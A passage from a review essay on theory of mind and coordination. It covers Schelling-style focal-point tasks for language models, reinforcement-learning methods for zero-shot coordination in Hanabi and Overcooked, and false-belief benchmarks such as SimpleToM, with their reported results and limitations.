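If there is one banana and two scorpions, the players would agree to put the token on the banana. But if there are two bananas and one scorpion, and the receiver can open two boxes, a token on one banana leaves her guessing about the second box. They would do better to agree that the token marks the scorpion, because she can then open the other two. People in these experiments switched between the two meanings from one round to the next, and their partners understood them.

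This result is hard to get from nested prediction. A receiver who doesn't think about the sender will probably open the marked box. A sender who expects that should always mark a banana, and a receiver who expects that should always open the marked box. Adding more steps of prediction never turns the token into a warning. In team reasoning, a related idea, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what he will do?" Economists have tested this idea with games in which team reasoning and a best response to a random partner lead to different choices. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, although players varied a good deal.

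Virtual bargaining does not replace focal points. If Ana and Ben could talk, they would be happy with either gate, so Ana can't work out which to choose by imagining the conversation. Virtual bargaining also works only if both partners imagine the same agreement. If Ana thinks there is only a 60% chance that Ben reasons this way, and that he will otherwise hunt near home, she should still stay near home.

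### Language models and focal points

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured success by the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. For example, if seven of ten players choose the same one of four options and the other three players each choose a different remaining option, the probability is (7 × 6) / (10 × 9), or 47%, compared with 25% for random choices.

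When told only to pick an option, the models matched one another more often than people did. This is weak evidence of an ability to coordinate, since nobody was trying to match and people's tastes differ more. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues.

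Letting a model reason for longer did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the list, so a partner who also chose the first option, but from a different order, would choose something else. The models did as well as people or better when Aharon and colleagues simply asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. They evidently had much of the cultural knowledge but did not use it unless prompted. The main results come from open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind the best systems.

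### The tailor and the surgeon

Those questions don't test whether a model adjusts its choice to what its partner knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST) to test this. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They can't communicate, and they win if they choose the same word. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both less closely, and one is a common word that fits neither.

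In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. The researchers vary who knows the other's profession:

| | The tailor knows her partner is a surgeon | The surgeon knows his partner is a tailor | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Yes | Yes | *stitches* |
| **Asymmetric** | Yes | No | *scalpel* |
| **Zero knowledge** | No | No | *bicycle* |

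The prompts also tell both players who knows what, so the surgeon in the asymmetric game knows that his partner knows his profession.

In the symmetric game, *fabric* and *scalpel* each favour one player, and nothing determines which player should give way. *Stitches* belongs to both trades, so it is the natural choice for both players. A model can find it by association, without considering what its partner knows.

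In the asymmetric game, the surgeon has no reason to think *stitches* or *fabric* would matter to his partner. He knows that his partner has been told he is a surgeon, so *scalpel* is his best choice. The tailor has to realise this and choose *scalpel* too, rather than *fabric*, which fits her own trade, or *stitches*, which fits both.

With zero knowledge, neither player knows who the other is, so each should ignore their own profession and look for a word that would stand out to a stranger. The tailor should not choose *fabric*, even if it tempts her, because her partner doesn't know she is a tailor, and the surgeon should avoid *scalpel* for the same reason. According to Rocca and colleagues, the word that would stand out to a stranger is *bicycle*.

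They ran ten such scenarios in all three conditions, prompting the model to give only a word, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. That makes 90 games for each of 14 models, or 1,260 in all. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only full-size frontier model tested.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and its copy both chose the expected word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game, whichever prompt they received. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half the symmetric games and about 20–30% of the asymmetric ones. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time, so the weaker models did better than chance but weren't reliable. In the asymmetric games, the player who knew more usually made the mistake. For example, the tailor would choose *fabric* or *stitches*,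 as if the surgeon knew she was a tailor.

Mutual ignorance was the hardest condition. Most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player, and even then they succeeded in only about 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. In a 2024 experiment, pairs of four- to eight-year-olds had to make the same choice about whether to try for a reward, which they could get only if at least one of them knew a secret code. They too generally found it harder to coordinate when they had to reason from what neither knew than from what both knew.

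The models' written reasoning helps explain the failures. In the asymmetric games, the most common problem was that models misjudged or ignored what their partner knew. One tailor, for example, began by stating that the surgeon knew her profession, although she had been told the opposite in the prompt. With zero knowledge, models most often treated the word for their own profession as if it would stand out to everyone. In many other games, both players correctly described who knew what but still chose different words. Prompts that asked for reasoning reduced lucky matches, but only the most capable models made up for this with more of the expected matches.

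These explanations come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged the reasoning of all the models, including its own. It also wrote the scenarios, so its score may be high partly because they rely on word associations it already tends to make. Rocca and colleagues have not yet systematically compared its judgements with those of people or other models. The scores are also rough, because each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, and one game changes a score by ten percentage points. Two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use nearly the same words.

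The scoring is also debatable, especially for zero knowledge. The players' only goal is to match, and two copies of a model could do so every time by choosing the first word in alphabetical order. In six of the ten scenarios, that is the unrelated word, so they would get full credit without considering what anyone knows. In the other four, they would still match, but Rocca and colleagues would not count their choice as the expected result. Such a private rule would be much less useful with a different model as partner, but EAST has so far paired each model only with itself. Rocca and colleagues have not tested people either, so it is unknown how often a real tailor and a real surgeon would both think of the bicycle.

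## Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners

Two copies of a language model could succeed at EAST with a private rule, such as choosing the word that comes first alphabetically. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often develop such rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. In self-play, it learns with copies of itself as the other players, so any habit that works with a copy is rewarded, even if a stranger could never make sense of it.

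Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. A human opponent's mistakes can only help a program that has prepared for a perfect opponent. In one of their examples, the program expects 3 points and gets 7. But when partners share the reward, a mistake hurts them both, and in the cooperative version of the example the program expects 8 points and gets 1.

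### A card game about hints

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation. Each of the two to five players can see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, in ascending order, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses one of the team's eight tokens. Discarding a card restores a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the official rules, a team that loses all three lives gets a score of zero.

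A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of every card it needs to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is red. He doesn't know its rank, but she had little reason to mention the colour unless he could play the card, so he plays it. According to Bard and colleagues, beginners reason like this in their first game.

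Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Ana tells a third player, Cara, that one of Cara's cards is a 2. The white stack is ready for a 2, so Cara assumes the card is white and plans to play it. The card is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Ben, whose turn comes before Cara's, can see her card and foresees her mistake. The hint makes sense to him only if he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, and Cara's red 2 then fits. Ana has used one token to get two cards played, by giving Cara a false belief and trusting Ben to notice.

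Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on conventions first. Researchers often test it through cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. Bard and colleagues did this with two-player agents. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others.

### Reasoning in public

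Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a form of theory of mind into their agents. On each turn, the agents go through four steps:

1. All players share one estimate of the hidden cards, based only on what everyone has seen.
2. From this estimate, they all work out the same rule, which gives an action for every hand the player whose turn it is might see.
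3. That player looks at her partner's cards and does what the rule prescribes.
4. Everyone sees her action and rules out all the hands for which the rule prescribes a different one.

Suppose everyone knows that Ben holds a red card, and the shared estimate is 30% that his newest card is playable. Under the rule, Ana hints red if that card is playable and discards otherwise. A red hint therefore raises the estimate to 100%, and a discard lowers it to zero. These updates follow Bayes' rule, with likelihoods of 1 and 0. The players don't have to reason about endlessly nested beliefs, because the estimate and the rule are common knowledge.

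These agents averaged 24.17 points when playing with copies of themselves and got a perfect score in 59% of games. They had learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases. About 40% of the agents' information about the cards came from conventions rather than from the literal content of hints or from counting cards.

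The method assumes that each player knows exactly how the others choose. If a human partner says "red" simply because the card is red, the agent will draw a conclusion she never intended.

### The tenth lever

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how self-play leads agents to fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players each pull a lever, and they earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, because the two then earn 1 point every time. Two agents trained separately each settle on one of the nine at random, so they have a one in nine chance of matching and average 0.11 points. If they both pulled the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9 every time.

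The players share no labels for the levers, so they cannot rely on a cultural focal point such as Grand Central Station. Only the tenth lever stands out, because its payoff is different. It would be the best choice even if it paid just 0.2, because guessing among the other nine pays only 1/9 on average.

Other-Play trains agents to find such options. It shuffles the labels of everything interchangeable, separately for each player, so an agent that always pulls lever 3 finds that its copy pulls any of the nine. Formally, the method looks for the strategy π that maximises

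E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their average score, and E is the average over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) reaches the tenth lever in another way, by allowing only strategies that treat interchangeable levers alike.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them between partners during training. If one player's red is the other's blue, the agents cannot settle on "red" to mean "play your newest card". Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying their random starting points and network designs. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with one another. Other-Play raised the score with one another to 15.32. Also training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable helped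 at least as much, raising it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but in this test they kept their points when that happened. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. Agents with nearly identical training can therefore coordinate well with one another but poorly with people, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with humans.

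Other-Play assumes that the partner has had the same kind of training and differs only in which interchangeable option it chose. The designers also have to list those options beforehand, and according to *OvercookedV2* (2025), the options in a cooking game change from one kitchen to the next. Some private codes also still work after the options are shuffled. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so swapping the colours had no effect on the code. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-stage lever game in which separate Other-Play runs can still reach incompatible solutions.

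### Off-belief learning

Private codes depend on what players read into each other's past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, therefore train an agent to treat everything its partner has done so far as random, but to expect sensible play from now on. A random hint is still true, so "your third card is green" tells the agent that the card is green and nothing more. Because the agent expects its partner to use information well, it also has a reason to give useful hints. It values its position as

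V(h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) × V(s, π₁)

where h is what the agent has seen, and the sum runs over every possible state of the game s. The random strategy π₀ stands for the past, and π₁ is the strategy that the agent is learning and expects both players to follow from now on.

In a simple test game, Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can't. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses the pet correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. If he declines to guess, they gain 0.5 points. Alice can signal with a light at no loss of points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code for the pet. They earn 10 points when playing with a copy of themselves, but with other agents they lose 10 about half the time, so their average score is about zero.

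In off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so guessing would be worth nothing on average and he would take the 0.5. Alice therefore lets him see the pet, which earns them 10 − 5 = 5 and works with any partner trained the same way. The one-step thinkers from the model of limited-depth reasoning expect Bob to guess at random whatever he sees, so they end the game for 1 point.

Repeating the process adds nested reasoning one step at a time. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 agent, so it assumes that its partner meant a hint to be useful. Hu and colleagues compared the methods in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores with a bot that imitates recorded human games:

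| Training | With copies | With separately trained agents | With the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Limited-depth reasoning** | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

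Level 1 players can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. Higher-level players cooperate almost perfectly with one another, but lose about a third of the available points when paired with the human imitation.

Off-belief learning also needs players to take turns. If Ana and Ben choose between the two market gates at the same moment, they have no past actions to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. The agents don't adapt to a partner during a game either. Like the Bayesian Action Decoder and Other-Play, off-belief learning fixes an agent's assumptions about partners before it meets one.

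Agents that learn from human games can do well with a range of people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two such agents with Hanabi players of mixed ability. Both outscored human experts with more than 500 hours of experience paired with the same range of partners. The experts were clearly better when their partner was another expert, though each group played only a few games.

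Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers human-like Hanabi bots as test partners. The team hosts the bots itself to keep the evaluation fair. It released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that learn from little data.

### Cooking with people

In the usual version of Overcooked, players have no hidden information, but they must divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In Carroll and colleagues' version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup on a plate for 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games in each, and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner.

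Sixty people each played with this agent, a self-play agent or an agent from a small population that had trained together. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was significant, but Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, many because the person was provoking the agent instead of cooperating. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

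The self-play agents failed because they were rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot, and waited for the person to serve its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents would only go one way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which a fixed imitation of a person can't do. This may be why the agents' scores differed less with real people than with imitations.

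A wrong model of a partner can hurt coordination. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that predicted its partner's moves and planned its own around them. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, an imitation bot. When it instead predicted the partner's moves using a second imitation bot, trained on different games, it often got stuck in loops and scored far lower.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) varies the training partners instead of using a human model. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points and saves a copy of each before training, halfway through and at the end. It then trains a new agent with these 96 partners, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The different starting points produce different conventions, such as going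 clockwise or anticlockwise, and copies saved at different stages differ in skill.

The next table gives the average number of soups that the new agent and a test partner delivered together:

| Training partners | With a human imitation | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 96** | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| **Fully trained copies only** | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| **Fully trained copies only, varied network designs** | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

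The variation in skill made a large difference, but the number of agents mattered less. Using 4 agents instead of 32 still gave 8.4 soups with the human imitation, and using 128 gave only 10.8.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with agents trained by every method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model (*p* < 0.001 for each). People also preferred this agent to the others, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model (*p* = 0.047). Like the people, it used both pots about equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. But Strouse and colleagues built their human model from only five games per kitchen, half of which they kept for testing. With a better model, the agent trained with it might have come closer to matching the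 Fictitious Co-Play agent.

All 96 partners also had the same aim. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook tomato soup in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Designers can prepare agents for partners with different aims by varying the training partners' goals. For example, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives each training partner random extra rewards.

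Other methods deliberately train agents on different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such agent, CoMeDi, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. These participants scored higher with CoMeDi than the 3.25 average for people paired with an expert human (*p* = 0.045).

### Partner models or varied training

Fictitious Co-Play has no explicit partner model, but its network has a memory, so an agent could learn to recognise during a game whether its partner is skilled or prefers to go clockwise. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, found that a population with more varied behaviour produced agents that coordinated worse with strangers. A population was more useful if it helped the agent to learn theory of mind implicitly. Variety may therefore help mainly when it gives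 an agent a reason to tell its partners apart.

In Overcooked, however, the benefit may have little to do with partners' minds. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only because its less predictable behaviour led the agent into more situations during training, but thought this unlikely. But *OvercookedV2* supports this explanation, tracing most failures in the original game to situations that agents had never met in self-play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report good results with people. They made some situations off limits in training, which exposed the agent to many kinds of poor partner. So a high score in the original Overcooked is weak evidence of theory of mind.

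Many recent agents combine varied training with a model of their partner. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduces TALENTS, the agent that beat BayesBeliefAgent on the Ring layout. TALENTS groups partners' strategies into types and estimates during play which type fits its current partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes a similar approach. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and kitchens during training. It also adds a prediction task, because an earlier attempt to vary both had performed poorly with standard networks.

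*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) sorts recorded Hanabi games by convention and trains a specialist for each one. The system adapts by simulating games that fit its beliefs. It achieved the best zero-shot scores so far, but with people it was only about as good as a leading earlier method.

*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DTPAgent, which uses an explicit partner model and needs no training on the task. One small language model predicts the partner's next action from examples of what that partner has done so far, and another predicts the result. The agent simulates possible futures for each action it could take, then chooses the action that leads to the best ones. When paired with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, including imitations of humans, it generally outscored population-trained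 agents, and it improved with more computing time. But it also benefits from planning ahead and from the language models' general knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much the partner model contributed.

On balance, agents can do well in Overcooked without an explicit partner model if their training is broad enough. The case for a partner model is stronger when partners differ in what they want or know, because no training population can include every combination. When all players can see all the useful information, Overcooked can't settle whether agents need such a model. *OvercookedV2* adds randomness, information that only one player has, and tasks in which players must work out how to communicate as they play.

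Even a task that requires players to form a convention may not require a model of the partner. In the repeated lever game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), all levers give the same reward, and each player sees them numbered in a different, private way. Two players who guess until they match, then keep choosing that lever, will succeed without thinking about each other.

Bard and colleagues suggested a more revealing test, in which an agent sees ten recorded games of its future teammates before it plays with them. An agent that can't learn about particular partners would gain nothing from the recordings, but one with a memory might gain just by recognising a type of partner it met in training.

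A harder test would combine familiar traits in a new way. Suppose an agent trains with partners who like tomatoes and see every order, and with others who like onions and miss some orders. It then meets Ben, who likes tomatoes and has missed the latest order. An agent that estimates separately what Ben wants and what he knows could predict that he will start on the wrong soup, and warn him. An agent that has only learned to recognise the two types of partner would have to treat him as one or the other, so it would misjudge either what he knows or what he wants.

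## What question-and-answer tests show about language models

Researchers can ask a language model where Maxi will look for his chocolate, which they can't do with a chimpanzee or a Hanabi agent. Most research on theory of mind in these models therefore uses short written stories followed by questions, many of which come from the tests for children.

### The transparent bag

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for Kosinski's tests, so that models could not answer from memory (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In the version of the study published in 2024, Kosinski tested 11 models, and GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children (Hu, Sosa and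 Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025).

Ullman (2023) replied to the first version within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which made small changes to the stories that should also change the answers. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent and she can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she thinks it contains chocolate.

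Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give failures like this more weight than a high average score. That seems right when the failures are systematic, since anyone who understands why the label misleads her would also understand why it no longer does. Kosinski's published scoring partly addresses the objection. To solve a task, a model had to get the false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four right, so a model that always attributed a false belief would have scored zero.

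Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container stories step by step to find out where models go wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Inferring what someone knows from what she can see is part of theory of mind, not just common sense about containers. Hare's chimpanzees did something similar when they did not treat a transparent barrier as a hiding place.

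### Comparisons with adults

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and 1,907 people. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models scored near the maximum on false beliefs, and GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony. The surprising result was on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In a typical story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, and the reader has to say whether the visitor knew that her friend had just bought them.

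Both GPT models did badly on the faux pas stories, in which a speaker offends someone without knowing it, while LLaMA2 did as well as people or better. Follow-up tests showed that both results were misleading. LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story suggested, and in the standard stories that answer is always correct. GPT-4 mostly gave no definite answer, because the story didn't state what the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 did well.

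Winnie Street and colleagues tested deeper nesting in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024). They wrote new stories and asked five models and a group of adults whether statements about the stories were true, with up to six layers of "she thinks that he believes". GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them on statements with six layers. People probably struggle with such statements partly because they lose track of the sentence, which is less of a problem for a model that has the whole text available. The result is also little evidence of how far a model would reason in a game. The players that Camerer and colleagues studied mostly thought only one or two steps ahead, even though many of them could surely have understood sentences with more layers.

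### Newer models

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because their developers trained them to do so. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave such models the classic tests and newly written stories based on Ullman's changes. The table shows the share of available marks, and the last two columns average the published scores for individual questions:

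| Model | Second-order Sally-Anne | Ten questions on changed stories | Four questions that require picturing the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, with reasoning** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 85% | 25% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| **Grok 3 mini** | 67% | 90% | 0% |
| **Claude, without reasoning** | 100% | 70% | 0% |

In one changed story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but it corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why. This fits well with De Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

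The questions that nearly every model got wrong are odder. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu will look on the chest. This was scored as wrong on the assumption that the flower is lying on the suitcase in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes back. A model that misses this may have misunderstood the physical scene more than Adu's beliefs, and a human reader might well picture the flower inside the suitcase. There were also only a few such questions, so the scores of zero are weaker evidence than they seem.

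Larger tests show the same mixed results. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turned 46 psychological tasks into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 22 models. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored 45% to 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Most questions on the older kinds of task are now so easy that they barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. On tasks about what another person perceives, the median model scored only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

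All the models had to reply with a letter straight away, so their scores may understate what the best of them can do with time to reason. GPT-5.1's score may overstate its ability, because it wrote most of the questions, and Tong and colleagues revised or dropped questions when its answer differed from those of the human annotators.

Asking for a probability instead of a single answer can show uncertainty that a right-or-wrong score doesn't. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for an object that someone had moved. GPT-5 put nearly 100% on the container where she had left it, whether or not the story revealed where the object now was. GPT-4o put about 77% on that container when the story revealed the new location and 43% when it didn't. This is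 the opposite of the curse of knowledge in people, who tend to give the original container a lower probability when they know where the object is.

### Familiar plots and telltale words

The text that language models learn from includes many retellings of Sally and Anne. Writing new stories prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but a new story with the old plot may only test whether the model knows the plot. De Haan and colleagues found that models wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. Claude did this with the flower, just before giving the wrong answer. Ullman's changes are useful because a model that relies on the familiar plot answers incorrectly.

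The wording can also give the answer away. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, note that many benchmark stories contain phrases such as "unknown to Amy", which signal that her ignorance matters. When a story has only two hiding places, a model can pass by naming the one where the object isn't, much like a child following Fabricius's rule. True-belief versions of the story detect that shortcut, and varying the order of the places detects models that favour the first or last one mentioned.

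Even a sound answer to one question leaves most of a model's understanding of the story untested. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories and then label each one, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. The highest accuracy for labelling beliefs was 86%, but the highest score for listing them was only 62% on F1, a measure that penalises both leaving out beliefs and including wrong ones.

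Many of the errors were about who had access to which information. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after the researchers had checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories, so some of the missing 38% may be disagreement between two models about which beliefs are worth listing.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The stories in SimpleToM have only two sentences. In one, the crisps inside a can of Pringles have gone mouldy, and Mary is carrying the can to the supermarket checkout. Gu and colleagues then ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once the model learns that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Three annotators had to approve every detail of each of the 1,147 stories. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%:

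| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| **GPT-5** | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| **o1-preview** | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing, so the models must often have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, even though they could state that she didn't. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep away and alert animal control. It made the same mistake after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning didn't address whether he knew about the snake. The children in Huemer's study also often recognised what Heinz didn't know but wrongly predicted where he would go.

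A model can do much better when the prompt includes its own earlier answer about what the character knows. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% at predicting the character's action and from 25% to 84% at judging it. GPT-4o's rose to 83% at predicting the action but only 42% at judging it. So a large part of the problem is that models don't use a fact they could easily work out.

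The way the story and questions are written may explain some of the errors. A story that opens with mould leads a reader to expect that the mould will matter, and "reasonable" could mean sensible given the facts instead of sensible given what Mary knew. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, which suggests that the wording isn't hopelessly misleading. I would still put less weight on the judgement question than on the one about what Mary will do, which is less ambiguous.

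The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß ran SimpleToM on three smaller open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% on awareness, 29% on actions and 26% on judgements, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported 88%, 39% and 55% for the same model. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each candidate answer, and differences in method like this may explain why the scores differ.

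Tests confirmed that reminders help. They raised Llama's score on actions from 29% to 63%. Showing the model an answered question from a similar story raised that score to 66% but lowered its score on judgements to 14%, so the example evidently didn't teach it to reason about what people know. The gap between scores on beliefs and scores on actions was much smaller on two other benchmarks, and in one case it was reversed. SimpleToM therefore shows that a model can correctly identify what someone believes and still mispredict what she does, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

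### What text alone can teach

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's performance on false-belief tasks the statistics of language could explain. They used 41 open-weight models rather than commercial ones because they could mostly check the models' size and training. Commercial models learn from human feedback and other training as well as from text, and their developers rarely publish the details.

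In one of their 12 stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is there. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log odds = ln P(garage) − ln P(fridge)

The log odds of "garage" over "fridge" should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. If the model gives "garage" 60% and "fridge" 20%, for example, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. Each story had 16 versions, which also varied the order in which the two places appeared.

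Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether David had seen the move. The average model was right 56% of the time and the best was right 74.5% of the time. The 613 people tested, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher on average. But seven larger models that the researchers tested separately scored between 58% and 73%, so size alone may not close the gap with people.

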